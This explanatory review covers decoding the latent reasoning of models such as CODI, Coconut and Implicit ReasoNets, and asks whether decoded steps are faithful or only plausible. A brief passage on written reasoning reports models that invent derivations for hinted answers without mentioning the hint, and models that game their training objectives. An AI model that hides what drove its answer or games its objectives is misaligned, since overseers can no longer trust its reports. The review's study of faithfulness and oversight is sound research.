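# Can neural models that reason in latent memory explain their inference steps in human-readable form?

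## What latent reasoning is, and what would count as explaining it

Latent reasoning is multi-step inference that a neural network carries out in its internal vectors, without writing the steps as text. The usual alternative is an explicit chain of thought, in which a language model writes its intermediate steps in words or equations before answering, so a person can read and check them. Models that reason latently tend to answer faster, and a few come close to the accuracy of models that write their steps, but they leave no readable record. Researchers have therefore tried to recover readable explanations from the vectors. They disagree about how well this works and whether the explanations describe what the model computed.

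*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a school math problem. Walt walked 4 miles on Monday and six times as far on Tuesday. If he walked 41 miles in total from Monday through Wednesday, how far did he walk on Wednesday? A model with a written chain of thought prints 4×6=24, 4+24=28 and 41−28=13, then answers 13. If it had added 4 and 6 in the first step, a reader could see the mistake. The paper's latent reasoning model, also called CODI, feeds six vectors back into its own input, one after another, and answers 13 without printing 24 or 28. The output alone doesn't show whether the model multiplied, added and subtracted, or used a shortcut that happens to fit questions of this shape.

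### Vectors, attention and the output layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model used in many of these experiments), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and each updated vector is called a hidden state. Layers also contain attention, which brings information from earlier positions into later ones, in proportions the model computes for each input.

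After the last layer, the output layer scores every entry in the vocabulary against the final hidden state. The probabilities for the next token are softmax(Wh), where h is the final hidden state, W holds the output layer's weights, and softmax rescales the scores so that they sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Researchers can also apply the output layer to a vector from the middle of silent reasoning to see which tokens score highest, a technique called vocabulary projection or the logit lens.

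When a model writes "24", it reduces 768 numbers to one token, and the next position starts from that token's vector. Later positions can still access earlier hidden states through attention, so even an ordinary model does a good deal of computation that it never writes out. Latent reasoning omits the written steps entirely.

### Where a model can keep its intermediate results

If the 24 is not on the page, it has to be somewhere else. Designers have tried four places.

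The oldest of these is a shared memory, a set of vectors that the model learns in training and reads by attention at each step of inference. *Modeling Large-Scale Structured Relationships with Shared Memory for Knowledge Base Completion* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2017) used one to fill in missing facts, such as a person's nationality. *Beyond Words* (Orlicki, 2025) proposed a variant in which the memory starts empty and the model writes to it and reads from it while processing the input. Orlicki also sketched a small add-on that would turn the memory's contents into a written chain of thought, but did not build it. The experiments measured only training loss on Shakespeare's text, which is weak evidence about reasoning.

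Most of the recent evidence comes from a different design, in which the model produces a vector as an intermediate step and then takes it back as input, where a word would normally go. Such a vector is a latent thought. The two standard examples are CODI and Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, put both into one notation, which in slightly simplified form reads:

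hₜ = F(x, z₁, …, zₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here x is the question, F is the network, and hₜ is the final-layer hidden state at the last position. At t = 0 there are no thoughts yet, so h₀ depends only on the question. The function g prepares the hidden state for use as the next input. In Coconut, g leaves the hidden state unchanged. In CODI, g is a small two-layer network followed by a rescaling step. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and another switches it back to write the answer.

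Both models usually use six latent thoughts, whatever the question. Hao and colleagues reached six by giving arithmetic problems two thoughts for each of three steps, and logic problems one thought for each of up to six steps. Shen and colleagues matched that number, and found that accuracy peaked at six when they tried others.

#### How Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions

Both models learn latent reasoning from written solutions, not from questions and answers alone, and how they use those solutions affects what to expect in the vectors.

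Coconut's training replaces the written solution with latent thoughts in stages. On Walt's problem, the model would first learn to write all three equations. In the next stage, two latent thoughts would replace 4×6=24, and the model would still have to write the other two equations and the answer. Four thoughts would then replace the first two equations, and finally six would replace all three. (For longer solutions, one more stage deletes whatever solution text remains.) The training loss counts only the remaining text. As Hao and colleagues point out, this rewards a thought for helping to predict what comes next, not for compressing the equation it replaced. A thought that encodes 24 would help, but a thought that encodes something else might also help.

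Coconut's accuracy depends heavily on its staged training. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Coconut built on GPT-2 answered 34.1% correctly. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained on the final format from the start, accuracy fell to 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer with no intermediate steps. A model that wrote out its steps reached 42.9%.

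CODI dispenses with stages and has one network play two roles. As teacher, the network sees the question with its written solution and learns to write that solution out. As student, it sees only the question, produces six latent thoughts and then answers. The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = αL_teacher + βL_student + γL_KD

The first two terms are ordinary text-prediction losses. The third, for "knowledge distillation", measures how far the student's hidden states are from the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", averaged over all layers. The idea is that the teacher's state at the colon has drawn in the written steps by attention, so a student that reproduces this state must have obtained the same information without writing out the steps. Shen and colleagues also delete the last equation from the teacher's solution, because otherwise the teacher could copy the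 answer from it, and the state at the colon would carry little reasoning for the student to imitate. Leaving the last equation in lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the distillation term instead lowered it to 24.5%.

CODI on GPT-2 scored 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for the same model trained to write its steps, and took about a third of the time per problem. On the larger Llama-3.2-1B the gap was wider, 55.6% against 61.6%. For the question of explanation, the design of the loss matters more than the score. Training constrains CODI's thoughts only through their effect on the answer and on the state at the colon. No term in the loss requires the second thought to hold the second result, or any thought to resemble a word.

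#### Memory tokens and repeated layers

Six latent thoughts require six sequential passes through the network, because each thought depends on the one before it. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) avoids this with a method called Reasoning in Memory, which appends blocks of special memory tokens to the question. By default, each block has two memory tokens between an opening and a closing marker. The tokens are the same for every question, but their hidden states vary because they attend to the question, and these states can hold intermediate results. The model doesn't have to feed anything back into the input, so it processes all the blocks in a single pass.

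A model could easily learn to ignore a row of identical tokens, so the training has to make it use them. In the first phase, the model must write the next solution step after each block. A mask hides the other written steps, so the model has to rely on the blocks and the question. In the second phase, the written steps are removed and the model predicts the final answer after every block. On Llama-3.2-1B, this gave 42.1% on GSM8k, against 36.9% for Coconut as trained by Aichberger and Hochreiter, and the first answer token arrived after 16 milliseconds, compared with 108 for Coconut. A written chain of thought scored higher, at 49.1%, but took 420 milliseconds. The first phase trains the model to put each block's content into writing, which would be useful for explaining its reasoning, but the second phase stops training this ability.

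The last place a model can reason latently is in its depth. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a word. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its opening layers P turn the input x into vectors e = P(x). A core block R then repeatedly updates a state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), starting from random numbers, and closing layers turn the last state into word probabilities. The model has eight distinct layers, two at the start, four in the loop and two at the end, but 32 rounds of the loop give an effective depth of 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132. Users can ask for more rounds on harder inputs, but this takes more time because, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes, each extra loop is another full pass through the shared block.

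Geiping and colleagues trained their recurrent-depth model on ordinary data, without the specially prepared step-by-step solutions used to train Coconut and CODI. This difference could affect how easily the model's states can be read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and CODI in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* and warn that their encouraging results may be a by-product of training on written solutions. A model that learns latent reasoning during its general training may keep its intermediate results in a form much further from words.

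### The two test sets

Nearly all the experiments on Coconut and CODI use arithmetic word problems, category puzzles, or both.

The arithmetic problems come from GSM8k-Aug. Its makers used GPT-4 to extend the training part of GSM8k to about 385,000 problems, and they reduced each solution to bare equations. In one problem, 30% of 600 employees got promoted and 10% received a bonus, and the solver must find how many got neither. The supplied solution, which researchers call the gold trace, is 600×30/100=180, 600×10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360. A gold trace is only one possible solution and can depend on unstated assumptions, in this case that nobody got both a promotion and a bonus. Dilgren and Wiegreffe set aside 125 of the 1,319 test problems because their gold traces did not end in the stated answer. They also drew on a companion dataset of alternative solutions, which brought the typical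 problem to five valid traces.

The category puzzles come from ProsQA, a dataset made by Hao and colleagues. Each question lists facts about invented categories and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. For example, one question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. It states that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, along with about two dozen other statements that lead elsewhere. The gold trace is the three-link path from Tom to lempus. The facts in each question form a graph, with 23 nodes and 36 links on average, in which only the correct category can be reached. Because the graph has many dead ends, a model that can look ahead should do better. Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, against 77.5% for the same base model with a written chain of thought. Blind guessing would score about 50%, since every question offers two options.

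The two sets suit this research because their problems have clear-cut steps, though few real questions have steps this clear. An inference step is a single move from available facts or results to a new result that a later step, or the answer, can use. Getting from 4 and 6 to 24 is one inference step, and so is getting from "terpus" to "brimpus".

### Decodable, plausible, faithful

A readable explanation states the inference steps in words, equations or named relations, so that a person can follow them from the question to the answer. Readability is an easy standard to meet, and researchers use three further terms to describe other strengths of an explanation or of the evidence behind it.

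Information is *decodable* if someone can recover it from a vector, whether or not the model uses it. Aswal and colleagues stress the difference between what an observer can extract and what the computation depends on. For example, the number 28 might be perfectly recoverable from a latent thought even though no later computation uses it.

The other two terms describe explanations, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes them. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reports the computation that actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines faithfulness more precisely. It requires the explanation to describe a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, which is a simplified account that keeps the real causes and effects. It divides this requirement into causal relevance,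 causal dependence, completeness and soundness, so the steps in the explanation must have mattered and the conclusion must have depended on them.

Walt's problem shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a latent model solves it by another valid method, subtracting Monday's 4 miles from 41 to get 37, then Tuesday's 24 from 37 to get 13. Suppose also that a text generator trained on gold traces prints 4×6=24, 4+24=28, 41−28=13. Every line is true and the answer matches, so any teacher would accept the explanation, but it is unfaithful because the model never used 28. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* identifies generators trained on example explanations as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. If a model instead wrongly adds 4 and 6, an explanation that reports exactly that is faithful even though the step is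 wrong, and it helps someone looking for the error.

Comparing an explanation with the gold trace cannot expose the fault in the first case. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the general point for written chains that checking only whether each step is consistent with the correct solution cannot distinguish genuine step-by-step reasoning from a story made up afterwards. A stronger test is to intervene by changing the intermediate result so that it no longer fits the question, then see what happens to the answer. If Walt's model subtracts 28 from 41, replacing its internal 28 with 30 should change the answer to 11, whereas the answer should stay at 13 if the model works by way of 37.

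When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut off latent reasoning early in Coconut and CODI, the models almost always gave the same answer on ProsQA, even with no latent thoughts. If we read the path from Tom to terpus to brimpus to lempus out of such a model's latent thoughts, the path would be readable and correct. But it would be poor evidence of how the model chose "lempus", because the model did not need those thoughts to choose it. It may have chosen the answer while it was still processing the question.

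Written reasoning fairly often fails to show how a model reached its answer, so it would be unfair to hold latent models to that standard. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes several such failures. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, and the chain of thought then contains logical-sounding reasons that don't mention the reordering. Models given the correct answer as a hint often invent a derivation for it without mentioning the hint. Some models make a mistake in the written steps and correct it before the answer without saying so. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers cut chains short, inserted errors or reworded them, and found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the chain. In one comparison from that review, models trained to reason were substantially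 more faithful than models without that training, though the comparison tested only one kind of hint.

A decoded explanation that looks just like a written chain of thought has therefore met an imperfect standard, because such chains are not always faithful. It may still be useful. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that people have read chains of thought and caught models gaming their training objectives, and they hope decoded traces will prove useful in the same way.

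Researchers on latent reasoning hold roughly four views of what can be recovered. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think that current models mostly follow ordinary solutions, and that many of these can be read using the model's own vocabulary. Others think that reading them requires a trained decoder, and build one either as a mode of the reasoning model or as a separate model that describes its internal states. Hao and colleagues think Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA hold several candidate paths at once, as in breadth-first search. If they are right, some latent reasoning can't be faithfully translated into a sequence of steps. Aswal and colleagues argue that a readable state is not yet an explanation, and want researchers to treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation" unless controls and interventions support more. These views differ on whether the answer depends on the latent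 steps at all, whether a decoded explanation matches what drove the answer, and whether results from such small models carry over to large ones.

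## How Implicit ReasoNets infer from a learned memory, and what their authors could read from it

Researchers faced the problem of explaining latent reasoning well before Coconut and CODI. In 2017, Yelong Shen, Po-Sen Huang, Ming-Wei Chang and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research (a different group from the one that built CODI) built a model that infers missing facts by repeatedly reading from a shared memory, and then tried to interpret what it was doing. They called the model an Implicit ReasoNet because it has to learn its inference procedure from data rather than follow a specified one.

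The task is to complete a knowledge base such as Freebase, a large collection of facts. Each fact is a triple made of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Obama, born in, Hawaii). Many facts are missing. Shen and colleagues cite a count in which 21% of the 100,000 most frequent people in Freebase had no recorded nationality. Given (Obama, nationality, ?), the model has to rank every entity in the knowledge base as a possible answer, ideally with the USA at the top.

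To infer Obama's nationality, a symbolic program would look for a path through known facts: Obama was born in Hawaii and Hawaii is part of the USA, so he is probably American. The path both produces the answer and explains it. But the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, and most don't help predict nationality. Earlier systems therefore relied on hand-designed procedures, such as random walks, to choose which paths to consider. Shen and colleagues wanted to avoid these procedures, but their model also lacks an explicit path that would explain its answer.

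### The algorithm

An Implicit ReasoNet keeps a state, a vector of 200 numbers, and revises it until it is ready to answer.

1. **Encode.** The model looks up a vector h for the entity and a vector r for the relation, each with 100 numbers, and joins them end to end: s₁ = [h, r].

2. **Decide whether to stop.** The probability of stopping is P(stop | sₜ) = sigmoid(W_c sₜ + b_c), where W_c and b_c are learned and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

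3. **Consult the memory.** If the model continues, it compares its state with each of 64 memory vectors mᵢ and gives each one a weight, aₜ,ᵢ = softmaxᵢ(10 · cos(W₁mᵢ, W₂sₜ)). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The result of the lookup is the weighted average xₜ = Σᵢ aₜ,ᵢ mᵢ.

4. **Update the state.** A recurrent network, which applies the same learned function at every step, combines the old state with the result of the lookup: sₜ₊₁ = RNN(sₜ, xₜ). The model then returns to the stopping decision.

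5. **Decode.** When the model stops, it computes oₜ = tanh(W_o sₜ + b_o) and ranks the entities by how close their vectors are to oₜ.

The standard model allows at most five steps. At test time it answers from whichever step had the highest stopping probability.

Every lookup returns a weighted blend of memory vectors, so no single lookup retrieves a fact such as "Hawaii is part of the USA". The formula multiplies each vector's cosine by 10, which gives a vector whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's about 2.7 times its weight. At that ratio, several vectors usually contribute to the result.

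The training data contains questions and answers but no intermediate steps, and doesn't indicate how many steps a question needs. Training maximizes

J = Σₜ (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₜ₋₁) vₜ Jₜ

where vₜ is the probability of stopping at step t, and Jₜ is the probability the model would give the correct entity if it answered then. The model earns more by stopping when its guess is good. As with Coconut and CODI, nothing in the objective requires an intermediate state to stand for an intermediate fact.

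### What the memory can hold

The memory vectors start as random numbers, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the model. Older designs, such as memory networks and neural Turing machines, store their inputs directly, for instance one triple or one supporting sentence per slot. A high attention weight in such a model at least points to a particular fact, though researchers dispute whether attention weights explain an answer. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) compares the Implicit ReasoNet with SAN, a reading-comprehension model that also updates a state by querying a memory several times. SAN builds a new memory from each passage, with one vector per word, so its attention points to places in the text that a person can look up.

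An Implicit ReasoNet's memory has 64 vectors for 483,142 training triples, or about 7,500 triples per vector. Shen and colleagues kept the memory small to force the model to store information in a general, reusable form. In their example, if the model can find Obama's birthplace and the fact that Hawaii is in the USA, but fails to connect birthplace with nationality, training will adjust the memory until it makes the connection. They gave this example as motivation and didn't observe it happening inside a trained model.

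The memory is also a small part of the model's learned parameters. It contains 64 × 200 = 12,800 numbers, while the entity vectors, with separate sets for input and output, contain about 3 million. Much of the model's information about Obama or Hawaii is therefore probably stored in their own vectors, and even a perfect reading of the memory would miss it.

### Did more steps help?

Shen and colleagues tested the model mainly on FB15k, a sample of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. The usual score is hits@10, the percentage of test questions for which the correct entity ranks in the top ten. The Implicit ReasoNet scored 92.7%, and the best earlier system in their table scored 87.0%.

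The evidence for multi-step inference came from varying the maximum number of steps. Hits@10 was 80.7% with one step, 87.4% with two and 92.7% with five, then fell to 88.8% with eight. The average rank of the correct answer kept improving, from 55.7 with one step to 32.9 with eight. Changing the memory size mattered less. With five steps, hits@10 stayed between 88.7% and 92.7% as the memory grew from 32 to 4,096 vectors.

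The gap between one step and five is weak evidence that the model reasons in steps, because the one-step model is a poor baseline. It passes s₁ directly to the decoder without consulting the memory or running the recurrent network, so it amounts to a single learned layer on top of the entity and relation vectors. The five-step model adds both components and a lot more computation, any of which could raise the score. The rise from two steps to five is better evidence, since both models use the memory and the recurrent network, but it still doesn't show whether the extra steps carry out successive inferences or just refine a guess.

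### Three attempts to read the model

Shen and colleagues tried to interpret the model's states by translating them back into names. The first state is the vector for an entity joined to the vector for a relation, so every question corresponds to a point in the same 200-dimensional space. At each step, they looked for the known entity–relation pairs closest to the current state, and decoded the state to see what the model would have answered.

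Their main example asks for a position on the roster of the Milwaukee Bucks, a basketball team. The expected answer is "forward-center".

| Step | Closest known pair | Top three guesses | Rank of correct answer | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milwaukee Bucks, roster position | Swingman, punt returner, return specialist | 5 | 0.000007 |
| 2 | Phoenix Suns, roster position | Swingman, sports commentator, wide receiver | 4 | 0.012 |
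| 3 | Phoenix Suns, roster position | Forward-center, swingman, Cabinet of the United States | 1 | 0.987 |

The state has to start at the Bucks, and it then moves to another basketball team, the Phoenix Suns. The training data includes the fact that the Suns have a forward-center. This could be read as an argument by analogy, in which the Bucks have a forward-center too because they are a similar team.

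The readout doesn't really support that argument. Between steps 2 and 3, the three closest pairs stay the same and in the same order (the other two are the Minnesota Golden Gophers and the Sacramento Kings). Yet the correct answer rises from fourth place to first, and the probability of stopping jumps from about 1% to 99%. We can't tell from the names what changed in the state to settle the answer. A nearest-neighbor search also returns a name even when the state is far from every known pair, and Shen and colleagues list the names without the distances. They didn't move the state away from the Suns to see whether the answer changed, so in the terms introduced earlier, the analogy is plausible but nobody has shown it to be faithful.

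Two further examples show the guesses at each step without the closest pairs. Asked who produced *War and Peace*, the model moves the correct answer, Carlo Ponti, from 13th place to 7th to 1st. Its top guesses at the second step are Billy Wilder, William Wyler and Elia Kazan. Asked for a profession of the novelist Dean Koontz, it ranks "author" first at the first step and "actor" first at the remaining four, with the expected answer, "film producer", third at the end. The guesses look like successive drafts of an answer, since it's hard to see "actor" as a premise from which "film producer" follows.

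In their second attempt, Shen and colleagues looked at the memory itself. For each memory vector, they averaged the attention it received from questions about each relation, then listed the eight relations with the highest averages. For each of the six vectors they show, most of the listed relations share a theme, which they labeled by hand. One vector responds to marriages, breakups and people who lived together ("family"), another to causes and symptoms of illness ("disease"), and the other four to people, to films and awards, to sports, and to television. Some relations don't fit their vector's theme, such as one about bridge partners in the film vector and one about Olympic medalists in the disease vector.

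These labels indicate which kinds of question draw on a vector, but not what the vector contributes or which facts it helps to combine. Knowing that a question about Obama's nationality draws on the "person" vector (nationality is one of its top relations) doesn't show whether the model used the fact that he was born in Hawaii. Deleting the disease vector and checking whether accuracy fell only on medical questions would have been a stronger test even of the labels, but the published analysis contains no such intervention.

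For the third attempt, Shen and colleagues built an artificial task whose answers are paths. They placed 500 nodes on a sphere and connected each to its nearest neighbors. The training data contained pairs of nodes and the shortest path between them, but not the graph or the distances. They also removed examples whose paths contained one another, so the model had to combine pieces of training paths to find a new one and couldn't copy an answer.

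The Implicit ReasoNet recovered 1,319 of 10,000 test paths. A standard sequence-to-sequence network of similar size recovered 904, and a dynamic-programming search without the distances recovered 589. Of the paths the Implicit ReasoNet produced, 76.9% at least connected the two nodes, compared with 69.1% for the sequence-to-sequence network. These results are better evidence of inference than the FB15k scores because the task rules out the most obvious shortcut, but the model still failed to recover about 87% of the test paths.

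The intermediate states are easiest to read in this task because the decoder can turn each one into a complete path. In the published example, the model must find a path from node 215 to node 493. Its first three paths don't exist in the graph. The fourth, through node 140, is valid but has length 0.77. The fifth, through node 101, has length 0.70 and is correct. Shen and colleagues point out that the model needed to combine two training examples that pass through node 101 and recognize that the route through node 140 is longer. The readout shows only the five proposed paths, not these inferences.

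Shen and colleagues concluded that the model's inference procedure is quite different from the inference chains people design. A symbolic chain links two facts through a shared entity, as Hawaii links Obama's birth to the USA. An Implicit ReasoNet can alter its state and connect facts that are similar in meaning, even if they share no entity. They suggest this flexibility as a possible reason for the unfamiliar steps, but didn't test it.

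One of their two directions for future research, which later work took up, was to generate a "human understandable reasoning interpretation" from the shared memory. This idea was inspired by a method for explaining the individual predictions of any classifier. *RelNet* (2017), which introduced another network with a structured memory for entities and relations, also left interpreting what the model learns to future work.

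### The reversed facts in FB15k

A more basic doubt about the FB15k results is that most of the test questions may not need several steps of inference. Freebase often records a fact in both directions, such as (*A Room with a View*, directed by, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, director of, *A Room with a View*). The random split of facts in FB15k often put one direction in the training set and the other in the test set. A model can answer such a test question in a single step once it has learned that the two relations are reverses of each other.

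The problem was already known when the Implicit ReasoNet appeared. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen found that for 80.9% of FB15k's test facts, the training set already linked the same two entities directly, in one direction or the other. A simple model they built using only such direct links scored 80.4% on hits@10. Adding features for how often each entity fills each role raised the score to 87.0%, the figure Shen and colleagues list as the best earlier result. The Implicit ReasoNet's 5.7-point lead was therefore over a model that does no multi-step inference.

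Later checks confirmed the scale of the leak. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wrote a program that only reverses relations, and it scored 66.0%. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, used Freebase's records of which relations are reverses and found that 70.3% of the test facts had their exact reverse in the training set.

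Akrami and colleagues also identified a second kind of easy question, which bears on the Milwaukee Bucks example. For some relations, every entity in one group goes with every entity in another. They cite team positions. All the teams in a professional league have the same positions, so predicting that a football team has a quarterback isn't very meaningful. On nine relations of this kind, a rule that fills in all the combinations averaged 98.3% on hits@10, slightly better than an established neural model. The Bucks question looks much the same, so the state's drift toward the Suns may only reflect that basketball teams have similar rosters.

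Reversed facts can't account for the whole score. Even if the Implicit ReasoNet correctly answered every question about directly linked entities, it would still need to get about 62% of the rest right to reach 92.7%. But a model doesn't need several inference steps to do that either. Akrami and colleagues found that ConvE, a single-pass neural network from Dettmers and colleagues, scored 61.2% on the part of FB15k without redundant facts, though Akrami's group defines redundancy a little differently from Toutanova and Chen.

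It's also unclear why extra steps helped so much on a test where a one-step rule does so well. The model may have needed the extra computation to apply that rule reliably. Toutanova and Chen were surprised that models based on learned vectors, even with hundreds of dimensions, failed to match their simple link-counting model. Shen and colleagues broke down their results by how many heads and tails a relation allows, but not by whether the reverse link was in the training set, so we can't tell which questions improved.

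### What the cleaned dataset showed

Toutanova and Chen made a harder version of the dataset, now known as FB15k-237. They took the 401 most common relations and kept only one from each set of duplicates or reverses, which left 237. They also removed every test fact whose two entities had a direct link in the training set. On this version, the score of their link-counting model fell from about 80% to 7.9%, and that of the relation-reversing program by Dettmers and colleagues fell to 1.4%.

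The Microsoft team later revised their work and renamed the model an Embedded Knowledge Graph Network. The revision, *Link Prediction using Embedded Knowledge Graphs* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2016), reports 46.4% hits@10 on FB15k-237, half the model's score on FB15k. (2016 is the date of the first version; the revision came after the 2017 workshop paper.) The two datasets differ in more than the leak, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the reversed facts had helped. At the time, the score was still slightly higher than the 45.8% the team listed for ConvE.

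The Implicit ReasoNet later lost that lead to ConvE, which scores each candidate in a single pass. *A Novel Embedding Model for Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) reports that the Implicit ReasoNet put the correct answer in the top ten 46.4% of the time, against 49.1% for ConvE, and Dettmers and colleagues report 50.1% for ConvE in the updated version of their own paper. The Implicit ReasoNet kept a better average rank, 211 against 244, but the top-ten results on the cleaned dataset don't show that repeated lookups bring a special advantage.

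Varying the number of steps on FB15k-237 would have been the most useful experiment, but the revision repeats that test only on FB15k. It also no longer lists human-readable explanations as future work, and instead proposes applying the model to question answering.

### Models that keep the path

Other researchers kept the path or the rule as part of the computation, so that they would have something to read afterwards. Neural LP, short for Neural Logic Programming, does this with matrices. Each relation has a table M with one row and one column per entity, and a 1 wherever the relation holds between the two. *DegreEmbed* (2021) writes the score of a candidate answer t, for a question about h and a rule with L relations, as

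score(t) = v_hᵀ M¹ M² … Mᴸ v_t

where v_h and v_t are vectors that pick out the two entities. For Obama, multiplying by the "born in" table moves the 1 from Obama to Hawaii, and multiplying by the "part of" table moves it from Hawaii to the USA. Each intermediate vector has one position per entity, so anyone can see that the computation has reached Hawaii. The 200 numbers in an Implicit ReasoNet's state have no such labels.

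Neural LP learns weights for the relations at each hop, because giving every possible rule its own weight would mean listing all the rules. This makes training practical but makes it harder to tell which rules the data supported. Suppose the model puts half its weight on "born in" and half on "works for" at the first hop, then half on "part of" and half on "based in" at the second. It might have learned this from two sensible rules, "born in, part of" and "works for, based in". But all four combinations get a weight of a quarter, so a person reading off the rules would also find "born in, based in" and "works for, part of", which the data may never have supported. *Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) notes that Neural LP learns rules that form a chain but misses those that branch or combine several conditions.

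MINERVA, introduced in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2017), walks through the knowledge base. It starts at Obama and chooses one labeled link at a time, based on the question and the path so far, until it reaches an answer. It learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards walks that end at the correct entity, so it needs no paths prepared in advance. The recorded walk faithfully shows how MINERVA got from Obama to the USA, because the answer is wherever the walk ends. It explains less fully why MINERVA chose "born in" over the other links from Obama, since a neural network makes that choice.

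Both models can use only the links recorded in the knowledge base. If it doesn't record that Hawaii is part of the USA, the path from Obama through Hawaii stops there, whereas an Implicit ReasoNet might still get the answer from the resemblance between Obama and other people born in Hawaii. A comparison with AMIE, a program that searches a knowledge base for explicit rules such as "if a parent is a citizen of a country, so is the child", gives an idea of how much this flexibility helps. On FB15k-237, Akrami and colleagues found that AMIE's readable rules put the correct answer in the top ten (hits@10) 47.7% of the time, slightly above the Implicit ReasoNet's 46.4%. But AMIE's average rank for the correct answer was 1,872, against 211 for the Implicit ReasoNet, so when its rules failed, they tended to leave the correct answer much further down the list.

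## The view that latent steps can be read with the model's own vocabulary

The Microsoft team tried to read their Implicit ReasoNet by listing the known facts closest to its state, but the names they got didn't explain its reasoning. Coconut and CODI are easier to read. On arithmetic problems, passing a latent thought through the model's output layer often yields a number that a person solving the problem would write down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, whose April 2026 study makes the fullest case for this view, conclude that the models they examined mostly follow ordinary solutions in compressed form.

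In one example, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, yogurts cost $5 for four, and the model must work out how much he spends in 30 days. The reference solution is 2×30=60, 60÷4=15, 5×15=75. CODI's six latent thoughts give seven hidden states, h₀ to h₆. For CODI on GPT-2, the top-scoring tokens for these states were 60, 17, 15, 2, 15, ">>" and 15, and the model then answered 75. Both intermediate results, 60 and 15, appear in the right order. The 17 isn't part of any step, and ">>" is part of the notation around equations in the training solutions.

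### How a vector becomes a word

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, write the full formula for vocabulary projection as

p(· | z) = softmax(W·LN(z) + b)

where z is the vector, LN is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output layer, W has one row per token, and b is a constant for each token, which many models leave out. A token scores highly when its row of W points in much the same direction as z. If one token scores 2 points above another, softmax gives it about 7.4 times the probability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe mostly ignore the probabilities and keep the ten highest-ranked tokens.

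Researchers often apply this technique to the middle layers of ordinary models, where it has a known weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a middle layer may organize its information very differently from the form the output layer is trained to read. A latent thought largely avoids this mismatch because it comes from the final layer, in place of the vector the model would use to pick its next word if it were writing.

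Another reason to expect latent thoughts to be readable is how the model uses them afterwards. Many small models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same table of vectors to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. Chang and colleagues explain that writing a word in such a model amounts to rounding the hidden state to the nearest vector in the table and feeding that vector back in. Latent reasoning skips the rounding. If a thought already lies close to the vector for "40", feeding it back should have much the same effect as writing "40" and reading it. This argument fits Coconut best because Coconut feeds the hidden state back unchanged. CODI first passes it through a small network, so the vector researchers read is not quite the one the model receives.

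Training probably helps too. CODI and Coconut both train the network to turn its final hidden states into the numbers of a worked solution, though neither requires a latent thought to resemble a number.

### Searching for a known solution

A few well-chosen examples like Terry's could mislead, because matches can easily occur by chance when there are ten tokens at each of seven positions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore wrote a backtracking search program to look for complete gold traces across the GSM8k-Aug test problems.

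Their illustration is a problem about Carmen, who takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace for her total time is 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70. The search runs backward from the answer:

1. It checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens where the model gives its answer.
2. It goes through the latent positions from last to first, looking for 30 and 40, the operands of the final step.
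3. When it finds 40, it starts looking for 5 and 8 at earlier positions. When it finds 30, it does the same for 10 and 3.
4. It succeeds if it finds a place for every number in the trace.

A looser version accepts numbers from the question as operands wherever they are needed, so for Carmen it has to find only 30 and 40 in the latent thoughts.

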